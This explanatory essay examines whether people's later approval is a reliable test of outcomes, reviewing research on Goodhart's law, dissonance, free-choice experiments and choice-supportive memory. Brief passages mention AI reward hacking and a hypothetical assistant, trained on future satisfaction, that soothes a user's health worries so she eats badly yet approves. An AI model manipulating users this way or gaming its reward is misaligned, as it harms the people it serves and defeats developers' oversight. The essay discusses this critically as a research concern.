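# Choice-supportive rationalization and later approval as a test of outcomes

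## What does it mean to judge an outcome by later approval?

People tend to like what they chose, remember it as better than it was, and accept what they cannot change. When this happens after a choice, it is called choice-supportive rationalization. The person forms beliefs or desires that make the decision look justified. This tendency matters outside psychology because doctors, governments and AI developers sometimes rely on later approval, which is a person's judgment after an outcome that it was good or that the choice behind it was right.

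After months of hesitation, a woman leaves the city she grew up in for a job elsewhere. Five years later, a friend asks whether she did the right thing, and she says yes without having to think about it. Her answer deserves some weight, because she knows the job, the neighborhood and what she gave up far better than she did when she was deciding, and better than anyone else does. But she has lived only one of the two lives. If she had stayed, she might have told the same friend, just as sincerely, that staying was right. If she would have approved either way, her approval does not show that moving was the better choice.

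### Goodhart's law and the missing target

Much of the interest in judging outcomes by later approval comes from problems with other tests. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that wants good research and counts publications. At first, the count and the research improve together. Then the staff, who have limited time, start writing variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

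Neth also gives a numerical example in which only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter, and the true value of a situation is x + y. Limited resources rule out any situation where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is more than 20. The best attainable situation has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.6. Someone who can measure only happiness, and who maximizes it, ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both started at 3, but raises it slightly if both started at 2, so pursuing an incomplete measure does not always do harm.

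We can call the fall a failure only if we know that x + y was what mattered, and real cases come with no such formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flaws in the scores that developers train them on, compares a proxy reward that developers can compute with a true objective that they cannot observe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and holds that nobody can express the true goal of a general-purpose AI system mathematically, so nobody can know in advance when further optimization will start to do damage. Neth requires only that some true utility function exist, at least up to rescaling, and not that anyone be able to write it down. But that doesn't give a person any procedure for telling whether a particular outcome is a failure.

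Some people therefore define a measure as having failed when pursuing it leads to outcomes that the people affected would later disapprove of. This definition doesn't require a complete statement of what anyone wants in advance. The woman who moved could not have listed everything she wanted from a city, or said how much of one thing she would trade for another, but she would have had no trouble telling her friend that the move had been a mistake. The definition also lets the people affected make the final judgment, which is a large part of its appeal.

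Versions of the idea predate today's AI systems. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a test that he and the economist Richard Thaler proposed for nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. The test is that a nudge aimed at people's own welfare should leave them better off by their own judgment. In psychiatry, according to *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Alan Stone gave the name "thank you" theory to the argument that doctors may hospitalize people who refuse, because many will later change their minds and may even be grateful. In machine learning, *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing human evaluators plausible simulated consequences of an AI system's output before they rate it.

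### How the approval criterion works

The approval criterion counts an outcome as a failure only if the people concerned later disapprove of it. Disapproval is therefore necessary for failure but not sufficient. Someone who applies the rule may still set aside the disapproval of a person who is misinformed, or who blames the new city for a divorce that would have happened anywhere. The rule doesn't let them set aside approval in the same way. If people approve of the outcome, or are merely indifferent to it, it is not a failure, whatever led them to that view. So the rule by itself errs in one direction, by failing to count bad outcomes as failures when people come to accept them.

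Suppose that later approval is a sum, a = v + b, where v is what the outcome is worth to the person and b is the acceptance boost, the approval an outcome gains merely by having occurred. The person disapproves when a is below zero. With a boost of 2, an outcome worth −1 gets an approval of +1 and passes the test. If every outcome gets the same boost, later approval still ranks outcomes correctly, and the only problem is that the pass mark is too low. If boosts vary, the ranking can also be wrong. For example, an outcome worth 1 with a boost of 3 gets more approval than an outcome worth 3 with no boost.

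Goodhart's law then applies to approval itself. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law, and two of them fit closely. Under "regressional" Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick the largest errors. Here the errors are the boosts. Under "causal" Goodhart, someone raises the measure by a route that leaves the goal untouched. (The remaining mechanisms concern measures that break down in extreme conditions and agents who game a measure for their own ends.)

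Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an imaginary case of the causal kind. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health does this more effectively than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but content. She might have found this outcome horrifying at the outset, but it passes the test of later approval because she now endorses it.

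Anyone who applies the criterion must also decide whom to ask, when, and about what. The woman might call her move a mistake after six months and the right decision after five years. Sunstein asks whether a person's judgment before the nudge should count, or only the one after it. The wording of the question also matters. Pettigrew (2023) points out in *Nudging for changing selves* that being glad of a choice differs from being glad that someone steered you into it, and that a person who wants to direct their own life may welcome the choice but resent the steering.

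### Satisfaction, regret and acceptance

In everyday speech, people don't separate the several attitudes that later approval can involve. One of them, satisfaction, is contentment with how things are going. The woman may love her apartment and her colleagues but still judge that she should have stayed near her sick father. Or she may be lonely and overworked but think the move was right because it got her children into a better school.

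Gladness is closer to approval, but not quite the same. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) takes being glad that one did something to mean preferring what happened to the alternative, whether or not one feels happy about it. A person can have that preference and still think the alternative would have been better. Harman's example is a woman who had a child at fourteen. She may grant that her life would have gone better had she waited, yet not wish that she had, because she loves the child she has.

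Regret is the wish that one had chosen differently, and its absence is weak evidence of approval. An employee whose firm transferred her against her will made no choice to regret, but she can still strongly disapprove of the transfer. Other people have no regrets about a decision because they never think about it.

Acceptance means being reconciled to an outcome because it has happened, whether or not it was good. It comes most easily with an accomplished fact, a settled outcome that the person judging it cannot undo, since objecting then serves little practical purpose. Some people accept an outcome but still think it bad, which makes their acceptance easy to distinguish from approval. The approval criterion becomes unreliable when acceptance gradually turns into approval, so that "I have made my peace with it" becomes "it was for the best".

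Unlike attitudes that people actually hold, hypothetical endorsement is what a person would say under better conditions than the real ones. Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein's test as a question about what someone would say if they had all the time they needed to reflect, had all the relevant evidence and did not think irrationally. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, uses a similar standard when it limits acceptable reliance on the model to reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

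Nobody can interview such an idealized person, so whoever applies the test has to infer what that person would approve of, which requires deciding what counts as irrational. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if nudged. This person cares much less about their old age than about the present. If that is an error, the idealized version of them would be free of it and would probably welcome the nudge, but if it is a rationally permissible preference, they might not. Theorists disagree about which it is. Using actual approval avoids this dispute, but it means accepting people's judgments along with any rationalization they contain.

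### Why approval rises after the event

The woman was doubtful on the day she left and is certain five years later. There are three main possible explanations for her increased approval.

She may have learned that the move was good. The job turned out to be as interesting as she had hoped, and the winters were milder than she had feared. The new city had these merits all along. Approval that rises because she discovered them is good evidence about the outcome, and a friend considering the same move could use it. Such evidence can still mislead. Harman imagines an explorer who finds misleading signs of an important discovery and wrongly concludes that the expedition was worth the expense.

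She may have married someone she met in the city, made friends on her street, and learned which doctor to call. She is right that the city is good for her now. But she and the people around her created much of that good after she arrived, and she would presumably have built something comparable at home if she had stayed. Her values may have changed too. Pettigrew cites evidence that emigrants' values shift some way towards those of their new surroundings, so she may be judging the move by standards it helped to give her. Her approval is sincere and well informed about the life she has, but it is a poor guide to whether moving was better than staying, since she could have come to approve of staying in the same way.

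Or she may have rationalized. She sold her house and left her friends, and it would hurt to think she did so for nothing. (Cognitive dissonance is psychologists' term for the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with one's behavior.) So she dwells on what is good about the new city and plays down what she left. She believes what she tells her friend, even though the city may not have improved and she may have learned nothing new about it.

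The acceptance boost includes all rationalization but no learning. The life a person has built since the event is harder to classify. Its value is real, which is a reason to count it in the outcome's favor, but the outcome gained that value only because it occurred. The sum a = v + b treats v as fixed, but v changes over five years.

A survey taken after the move records only her answer, and each of these histories can produce the same one. Asking her before the move as well would show how much her approval rose, but not how much of the rise came from learning, attachment or rationalization. Asking for her reasons does not help much either, because a woman who discovered that the job was interesting and a woman who talked herself into thinking so will both say that it is interesting.

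*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports interviews with patients within two days of admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 changed their minds in the other direction. These results fit the "thank you" theory in part, but patients showed little sign of gratitude. Their views of how much others had coerced them stayed the same, and their feelings about the admission did not become more positive.

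The researchers then considered other explanations for the changed answers. Patients might have feared being readmitted if they sounded critical, or their mood might have improved. The researchers could test the mood explanation, because a better mood should also have improved patients' answers about fairness and pressure, and those answers had not improved. Other explanations remained possible, including that some patients had been ambivalent from the beginning and were more willing to admit it after discharge. A more serious problem for the approval criterion was that the researchers had no independent way to establish which patients had needed to be in hospital. A patient who had come to understand their illness could have given the same reply as one who had only come to accept the admission.

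Such a survey does not show how the same person would have judged the other outcome. Sunstein gives an invented case that includes both judgments. A default rule enrolls Mary in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap and has a high deductible. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world the default is Gold, which costs more and covers more, and there Mary prefers Gold. A survey in either world would show that she is content, but not that she would prefer the other plan if it were the default. Sunstein concludes that whoever sets the default has to assess Mary's welfare more directly. He still thinks the test is worth having because it rules out any option that people would dislike even after getting it. The more readily people come to like what they have, the fewer options the test rules out.

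## Does choosing something make people like it more?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether choosing something changes how much a person likes it. They usually find that people rate an option higher after choosing it and lower after rejecting it. For half a century, though, most of the evidence came from an experimental design that could produce this result even if nobody's preferences had changed. Most studies with better designs still find an effect, but researchers disagree about when and why it occurs.

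### Festinger's theory and Brehm's experiment

In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed that the discomfort of cognitive dissonance leads people to change what they think or do. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues give the example of Paul, who speaks out against animal cruelty while eating a steak. To relieve the discomfort, he could stop eating steak, but it may be easier to persuade himself that "ethical meat" does animals no real harm.

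According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, Festinger defined the size of dissonance as the proportion of conflicting to supporting thoughts, with important thoughts counting for more. Someone who picks a sunny, cheap apartment over a dark, expensive one has few conflicting thoughts, while someone who picks between two equally good apartments has more, because she must accept the faults of the one she took and give up the merits of the one she turned down. The theory therefore predicts that people will change their attitudes most after difficult choices.

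The standard test of this prediction is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants first rate a set of items, such as household appliances. Each participant then chooses between two items they rated about equally. Finally, participants rate all the items again.

Suppose a participant rates a toaster and a radio 6 each, chooses the toaster, and then rates the toaster 7 and the radio 5. Psychologists call this change in the ratings the spreading of alternatives. The spread is the chosen item's lead over the rejected item in the second ratings minus its lead in the first, so here it is 2.

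Brehm found a positive spread, and so did dozens of later studies. The spread was typically larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, as Festinger's theory predicts. Researchers have also used the design with four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia, according to *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013).

### How fixed preferences can produce a spread

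In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out a problem with this evidence. Ratings measure preferences imperfectly, since people rush, lose concentration or hesitate between two numbers, so two items with the same rating may not be equally liked. A participant's choice between them gives some information about which one she already preferred, and the experimenter then uses that choice to label the items "chosen" and "rejected".

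Suppose the toaster is really worth 7 to a participant and the radio 5, and neither value changes. In the first round she underrates the toaster and overrates the radio, so both get a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and offers her the pair as a difficult choice. She will usually pick the toaster, because she likes it more. In the second round she makes new errors, but these cancel out over many participants like her, and the second ratings average 7 and 5. The chosen item's rating has risen by a point and the rejected item's has fallen by one. The spread is 2, as in the earlier example, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

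Some participants will pick the radio by mistake. On average, their rating of the chosen item falls from 6 to 5 and their rating of the rejected item rises from 6 to 7, a spread of −2. If 80% pick the toaster, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2. The average would be zero only if people chose at random.

Many researchers used a control group, whose members rated the items twice without choosing between them, but this did not solve the problem. Since the control group had no chosen items, researchers measured how much the gap grew between the item first rated higher and the other one. To make the groups comparable, they dropped any participant in the choice group who had picked the lower-rated item. About a quarter of participants do this, according to Chen and Risen, and their second ratings are the most likely to shift in favor of the lower-rated item. People like them remained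 in the control group, so the gap would have grown more in the choice group even if choosing had no effect.

Izuma and Murayama demonstrated the problem by simulation. They programmed ten artificial participants with fixed preferences for 80 items, put them through Brehm's three steps, and repeated this 10,000 times. Chosen items still ended up with higher ratings than rejected ones. Difficult choices produced a clear spread and easy choices produced almost none, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign of dissonance. Easy choices had little effect because a choice between a well-liked item and a disliked one adds little information to the first ratings. The same artifact could produce a spread in people with amnesia, since it doesn't depend on remembering the choice, so the spread found in them may not be evidence of an unconscious process.

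Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the spread must be positive even when preferences are fixed, as long as ratings are right on average but imperfect and choices at least partly follow preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this does not always hold.

For example, suppose the toaster and radio still have true values of 7 and 5, but their first ratings are 8 and 4. This time the errors have exaggerated the difference instead of hiding it. The second ratings again average 7 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. A participant who picks the toaster then has a spread of −2, and one who picks the radio has a spread of +2. If 80% pick the toaster, the average spread is −1.2.

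Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a full model that meets Chen and Risen's assumptions and can produce a negative spread. They also proved that the original claim holds when the two first ratings are identical. They still regard Brehm's design as flawed, because a sound test should find no change in people whose preferences are fixed. But they think the older studies are still informative, since a bias that can go in either direction would not explain why so many found a positive spread.

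That defense is weaker than it looks, because experimenters who wanted difficult choices picked items with equal or nearly equal ratings. The bias is positive when the ratings are equal, and Lee and Holyoak (2023, *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*) note that simulations give the same result when the difference is small enough. The older studies therefore mostly used the kind of pair for which a false positive is most likely.

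### Experiments that avoid the artifact

One solution is to have participants rate the items twice before they choose, so that the choice cannot have caused any difference between the two ratings. Chen and Risen ran experiments in this order and still found a spread, which confirmed that the artifact occurs with real people. Researchers can use the same order as a control. In the example with equal first ratings, both orders would give a spread of 1.2 if choosing had no effect. If the usual order gave 1.7, the additional 0.5 would be an estimate of the effect of choosing.

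Studies using this control have had inconsistent results. In *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017) list some that found no effect, some in which only the ratings of rejected items fell, and others in which only the ratings of chosen items rose. They suspected that the inconsistency was partly due to the use of ratings, since giving a snack a 5 rather than a 6 has no consequences for the person rating it.

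So the researchers asked hungry participants how much of a four-dollar allowance they would pay for various snacks, only some of which would be available in an auction afterwards. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much bought the snack at that price. This gave people a reason to bid what the snack was worth to them. After the researchers subtracted the artifact, choosing a snack raised what people would pay for it and rejecting one lowered it, but only for snacks they could really buy. The samples were small (35 people in the first experiment's bidding group), but the result suggests that the effect also occurs when real money is at stake.

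Other researchers made sure that participants' preferences could not determine which item counted as chosen. In a 2010 study, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they had made a subliminal choice between two vacation destinations, when in fact the researchers had fixed the result beforehand. As Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it, people who believed they had chosen Greece came to like Greece more, and people who believed they had chosen Thailand changed in the opposite direction. (Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their stated choice, also separate what a person prefers from what they believe they chose.)

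Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a way to do this without deception. They selected two items at random, then paired one with something the participant disliked and the other with something the participant liked very much. The participant would almost certainly choose the first item and reject the second, but only because of what each had been randomly paired with.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that used designs free of the artifact, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and no evidence that publication bias explained it. This is good evidence that choosing does change what people say they like.

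The figure is a limited guide to later approval. The studies averaged about 51 participants each, and tests for publication bias can miss unpublished studies. Such experiments also tend to involve low-stakes choices, such as between snacks or imaginary vacations, and to measure the change in liking soon afterwards.

The spread is also hard to interpret because it is a gap between two ratings, which can grow when the chosen option's rating rises, the rejected option's falls, or both. If only the rejected option's rating falls, a woman who has moved to a new city will be more confident that moving was better than staying, but she won't think any better of the city. In an approval survey, the question "Did you make the right choice?" would pick up this change, but "Is your life here good?" might not. The acceptance boost can therefore depend on the wording of the question, and its size for either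 wording can't be inferred from an effect size for the spread.

A later experiment, reported in *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), found no effect. Online participants chose between lotteries for real money. Each first saw a target lottery beside another that was randomly selected to be clearly better or clearly worse. People who want more money should take the target when the other lottery is worse and reject it when the other is better, so the researchers could in effect randomize the choice. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had earlier chosen it or rejected it. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, and the sample was large enough to detect an effect of meaningful size.

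This result may not contradict the meta-analysis. Nobody gives anything up by taking a lottery that is better in every respect, so there was no dissonance to reduce. Lotteries also have explicit prizes and probabilities, which leave less room for reinterpretation than a vacation in Greece does. But the result makes it less likely that choosing something is enough to make people like it more, whatever they are choosing between. Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open whether choices that involve a real trade-off change preferences.

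### Arguing for something one opposes

Other experiments look at what happens when people act against their own opinions. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a tedious task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. The people who got $1 were more likely than those who got $20 to say afterward that the task had been interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but that people who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, so they reduced the conflict between what they had said and what they thought by coming to believe what they had said.

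Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. In the usual version, which psychologists call induced compliance, students write an essay in favor of a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to begin. Students who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their attitudes should change more. Many researchers came to see this sense of choice as necessary for the effect.

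Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment with only ten people per group, which had found a very large effect (d = 2.40). In most laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a tuition increase. One group wrote in favor of it after being reminded that they could refuse, and another was told to write in favor of it. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other topics for the university to consider. Students rated the policy from 1 to 9, and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

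| Group | Felt freedom to refuse (1–9) | Attitude afterwards (1–9) | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their attitudes. The two groups that argued for the policy had nearly the same attitudes afterwards (d = −0.03) and had moved by nearly the same amount (d = 0.02). Writing the essay did have an effect. Students who argued for the policy by choice ended up more favorable to it than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26), but they still strongly opposed it.

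The third group also became less hostile to the policy, without having argued for it. This may be because the first ratings averaged about 1.6, which left little room for errors to push them lower. Someone who had measured only the first group would have credited the essay with a full point of change, about half of which would have happened anyway.

Critics responded that the replication had not really taken away the students' choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones observed that students who were simply told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalyzed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), comparing students by how free they had felt, regardless of group. Among students who argued for the policy, those who had felt freer favored it more afterwards.

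In reply, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, pointed to nine earlier studies that had been taken as support for the theory although the low-choice group had felt even freer. They also argued that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. Students who hated the policy might have both felt less free writing in its favor and been harder to persuade, in which case the feeling of freedom would not have caused anything.

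Sleegers and colleagues also examined 104 earlier studies of this kind. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and none was preregistered. A study would need 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none had that many. It seems fair to give the replication more weight than the earlier literature on the effect of choice, though a stronger manipulation might still work. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a plan to use the same data to test whether the effect varies between cultures.

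For the approval criterion, the part that did replicate may matter more. Students moved towards a position after spending a few minutes arguing for it, whether or not anyone had reminded them that they could refuse. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that some of them may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. If so, an interviewer surveying later approval could raise the ratings by asking people to list an outcome's benefits before they rate it. The result also suggests that people might come to like things they did on instruction, which is relevant to outcomes that nobody chose.

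### What the change in ratings could mean

If the woman who moved likes her new city more partly because she chose it, her approval may be less informative, depending on why choosing it had that effect. There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true.

If Festinger was right, she approves more because she would otherwise feel uncomfortable, so the additional approval isn't evidence about the city. It may also hide bad results, since people have more to explain away after a disappointing choice. For example, if approval rose by 0.5 for an outcome worth 3 and by 2 for one worth −1, the gap between them would shrink from 4 to 2.5.

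The evidence for discomfort as the cause is mixed. In the replication, students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than students who wrote about other topics. But the more discomfort they reported, the less favorable they were to the policy afterwards, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort explained the effect of the essay. They note that they did not design the study to test this.

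Daryl Bem proposed a different explanation, self-perception, in 1967. He thought that people often have only a vague idea of what they want and work it out by watching what they do, much as they would with a stranger. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo. She remembers buying it before, assumes she had a good reason, and concludes that she likes it, but she may have forgotten that it was on special offer.

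On this account, the woman's later approval reflects whatever led her to move, so it carries some information if she decided carefully. But if she bases her approval only on having chosen to move, a friend who already knows about the choice learns nothing more from it, and counting both as evidence would count the same evidence twice. The blind-choice experiment shows how inferring preferences from choices can go wrong, because people drew conclusions about their taste in vacations from a choice they had never made.

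Lee and Holyoak give a more favorable interpretation, in which people improve their estimates of what things are worth to them while deciding. Someone who rates a hundred snacks one after another has no reason to think hard about any of them until she faces a close choice between two. If thinking harder gives her a more accurate view, her ratings will move apart before she announces her decision, so a wish to justify the decision can't be the only cause of the change.

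In one study, 178 people rated snack foods, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again. Some participants also used sliders on the choice screen to rate both snacks. Their ratings of the two snacks had already spread apart by the time they reported a choice. When the spread was larger, choices tended to be faster, more confident, and more consistent with the ratings. Part of the spread had disappeared in the final ratings.

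If people are refining their estimates, later approval is more informative than approval before the choice. The woman who had to decide whether to leave has thought about what she wants from a city, and her view afterwards will benefit from that. But bias can also make ratings move apart early. In earlier experiments by Edward Russo and colleagues, which Lee and Holyoak discuss, people who were already leaning towards one option interpreted new information in its favor. Confidence and speed can't distinguish refinement from bias, since a biased person can also be quick and sure. A better test would be whether the later ratings predict how much people enjoy the snacks, but Lee and Holyoak's participants saw only pictures. The fading also suggests that part of the spread was a temporary exaggeration that made it easier to decide.

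Cushman asks why people would have evolved to rationalize. Suppose you want cookies, believe they are in the kitchen, and walk to the living room by mistake. If you then decide that you never wanted cookies, you have made a second error. Rationalization would be harmful if all behavior came from good reasoning or mistakes like this one, but people also act on instincts, habits and social norms, which often contain useful information that the person has never put into words.

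Cushman gives the example of a baby who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without yet believing that heights are dangerous. If the baby then forms the belief that would have made pulling back sensible, it learns something true. Similarly, an adult who invents reasons for what she did may invent good ones, even though she didn't have them when she acted. Cushman claims only that this is beneficial on average.

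So even an invented reason can be evidence of what suits someone. If the woman left because of a vague unease about her old life, and only later decided that she had wanted more independence, her explanation is wrong about why she left but may be right about what suits her. The strength of this evidence depends on where the unease came from. A feeling built up over years of living somewhere probably reflects her interests, while a mood caused by a week of bad weather does not.

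The same reasoning applies to Sunstein's Mary, whose employer's default put her in the Bronze health plan. If she stays in it out of habit and later concludes that she must prefer low premiums, her conclusion is useful evidence only if someone made Bronze the default because it suits people like her. She would approve of the plan even if they had chosen it because it was cheap to administer.

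## Do people remember and defend their choices accurately?

To judge whether a decision was right, people have to remember what they were choosing between. These memories tend to favor the option they took, a bias psychologists call choice-supportive memory. In experiments, people have also given reasons for choices they never made. So someone can think carefully about a past decision and still misjudge it because she has the facts wrong.

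### Testing memory for rejected options

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two imaginary roommates, each with five good features and five bad ones. One, from England, was good at resolving conflicts and rarely in a bad mood, but bragged about family money and often passed out drunk at parties. The other, from California, had a car to lend and never borrowed things without asking, but was easily annoyed and left dirty laundry around the room.

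After 5 or 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw a list of all twenty features mixed with six new ones. For each feature, they said whether it had belonged to the English roommate, the Californian or neither. Other students did the same with job candidates or blind dates.

The researchers wanted to know which option a student's memory favored, so they scored the direction of her answers as well as their accuracy. If A is the English roommate and B the Californian, the score in favor of A is:

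(share of good features credited to A + share of bad features credited to B) − (share of bad features credited to A + share of good features credited to B)

A student with perfect memory scores zero, because each roommate had half of the good features and half of the bad ones. Suppose instead that she attributes 60% of the good features and 40% of the bad ones to the English roommate, and the rest to the Californian. Her score is (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4.

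Everyone may remember the English roommate too kindly, even students who turned him down. To allow for this, the researchers compared each student's score with the average. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.6, a student who scores 0.4 is half a standard deviation above average. Her final score is +0.5 if she chose the English roommate and −0.5 if she chose the Californian. If memory had nothing to do with choice, the final scores would average zero.

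| Decision | Students | Delay | Overall score | Good features only | Bad features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 min | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 min | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates | 77 | 45 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates (second sample) | 172 | 5 min | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Roommates (students crossed out the one they rejected) | 207 | 5 min | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

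All five overall scores were significantly above zero, mostly because of the good features. The bias was modest, though. When students recognized a feature, they matched it to the correct option 74% to 95% of the time, depending on the decision and on whether the feature was good or bad.

In three of the five groups, the bias extended to new features that neither option had. Students could not have picked up these errors while reading the descriptions, so at least part of the bias must arise when people try to remember.

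Mather and colleagues think the bias comes from a reasonable inference. A student remembers that one of the roommates had a car to lend, but not which one. She knows that she chose the Californian, and people usually choose the option with more advantages, so she concludes that the car was the Californian's. She can make this mistake without wanting to feel better about her decision. They note that strong feelings about a real choice could make the bias worse, but that people may also remember important choices in more detail, which would make errors less likely.

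### Assigned options and false reminders

This design has a weakness similar to the free-choice experiment's, because participants sort themselves into groups by choosing. An error about the options could therefore cause the choice instead of resulting from it. For example, a student who misread the page and thought the English roommate had the car would be more likely to choose him, and might repeat the mistake on the memory test.

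Researchers have therefore compared people who choose an option with people who receive one. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review of this research by Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), describes an experiment in which 94 undergraduates were shown pairs of houses, roommates and cars. Some students chose one option from each pair, and the experimenters assigned options to the rest. Only the students who chose showed the bias.

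Benney and Henkel added a third group, whose members believed that someone had picked their option in their best interest. This group's memories favored the assigned option about as much as other people's memories favored options they had chosen. People who were assigned an option without this belief remembered the alternative slightly more favorably.

The bias seems to depend on believing that somebody had good reason to pick the option. If people simply wanted to think well of whatever they had, any assignment should have produced it. A patient who trusts her doctor may therefore remember the treatments she didn't get as worse than they were, and approve more strongly of the one she got. Her approval would partly reflect her trust in the doctor, whether or not the treatment was the best one.

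Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested the role of belief more directly. They first had 80 students make five choices and return two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, and in those cases their memories favored the option they thought they had chosen. But their memories could also have shaped their beliefs, if students who best remembered an option's faults concluded that they must have rejected it.

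In a second experiment, the researchers controlled which options students believed they had chosen. A week after making their choices, 61 students received a memory test with one option in each pair already circled, and the researchers told them it was the one they had chosen. The first reminder was always true, to win their trust. Of the other four, two were true and two were false. Only four students said they thought they had chosen differently. The main analysis covered the 48 who expressed no doubts and could give reasons for every choice they had not made.

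Students' memories favored the circled option about as strongly when the reminder was false (a score of 0.50) as when it was true (0.47). Students also reported more vivid memories of features that supported the supposed choice, even features that had never appeared in the descriptions. This is strong evidence that believing one chose an option is enough to bias memory, whatever one actually chose.

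The students also seem to have had little memory of which features belonged to which option, so there was not much to distort. After a true reminder, they matched about 60% of the features they recognized to the right option. After a false one, they matched about 47%, when guessing would have given 50%. Some critics have therefore asked whether the experiment measured memory or only guessing. Henkel and Mather reply that remembering always involves some judgment about where information came from, and that the students felt they were remembering. Either way, a student who wrongly credits her choice with a good feature will think better of the choice. The distinction would matter more if she knew she was guessing, because she might then check.

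### How far the memory evidence goes

Lind and colleagues illustrate the possible distortions with a person who chose between two houses. She may remember a hole in the roof of the house she rejected when the hole was in the roof of the house she bought. This is misattribution, the error in the roommate experiments. She may distort a fact, remembering her house as 500 meters from work when it is a kilometer away. She may have a false memory of reading that the house was well insulated, when the description didn't mention insulation. Or she may selectively forget, remembering the short walk to work but not the leaking roof.

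The reviewers found good evidence only for misattribution, and only when researchers showed people a list of features and asked which option each belonged to. In everyday life, people more often have to recall the features. Depping and Freund found no choice-supportive bias when they asked people to do this for travel packages and hospitals. The woman who moved would also have to rely on recall if a friend asked whether she did the right thing, so it is uncertain how much of the laboratory bias would appear in her answer.

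Results on age and delay also conflict. One study found more bias in older adults, but four others did not. One found no difference in bias between a delay of 30 minutes and one of two days, while another found more bias after a longer delay when the options had been about equally attractive. Two days was the longest delay in any study the reviewers included, so the review provides no evidence about a choice made five years ago.

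Researchers also disagree about when people distort facts. In some experiments, people who were leaning towards an apartment interpreted new information about it too favorably, and later remembered it with the same error. In others, people had all the facts in front of them when they decided, which suggests that the distortion came afterwards. If distortion comes before the decision, asking people for their opinion just before they choose won't give an unbiased baseline.

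In a study by Mather and Johnson, younger adults showed more choice-supportive bias after thinking about how they felt about the options than after reviewing the details. The two groups remembered the features equally well. An approval survey that first asks about people's feelings could therefore get more favorable memories of their choices than one that first asks about the facts.

### Defending a choice one did not make

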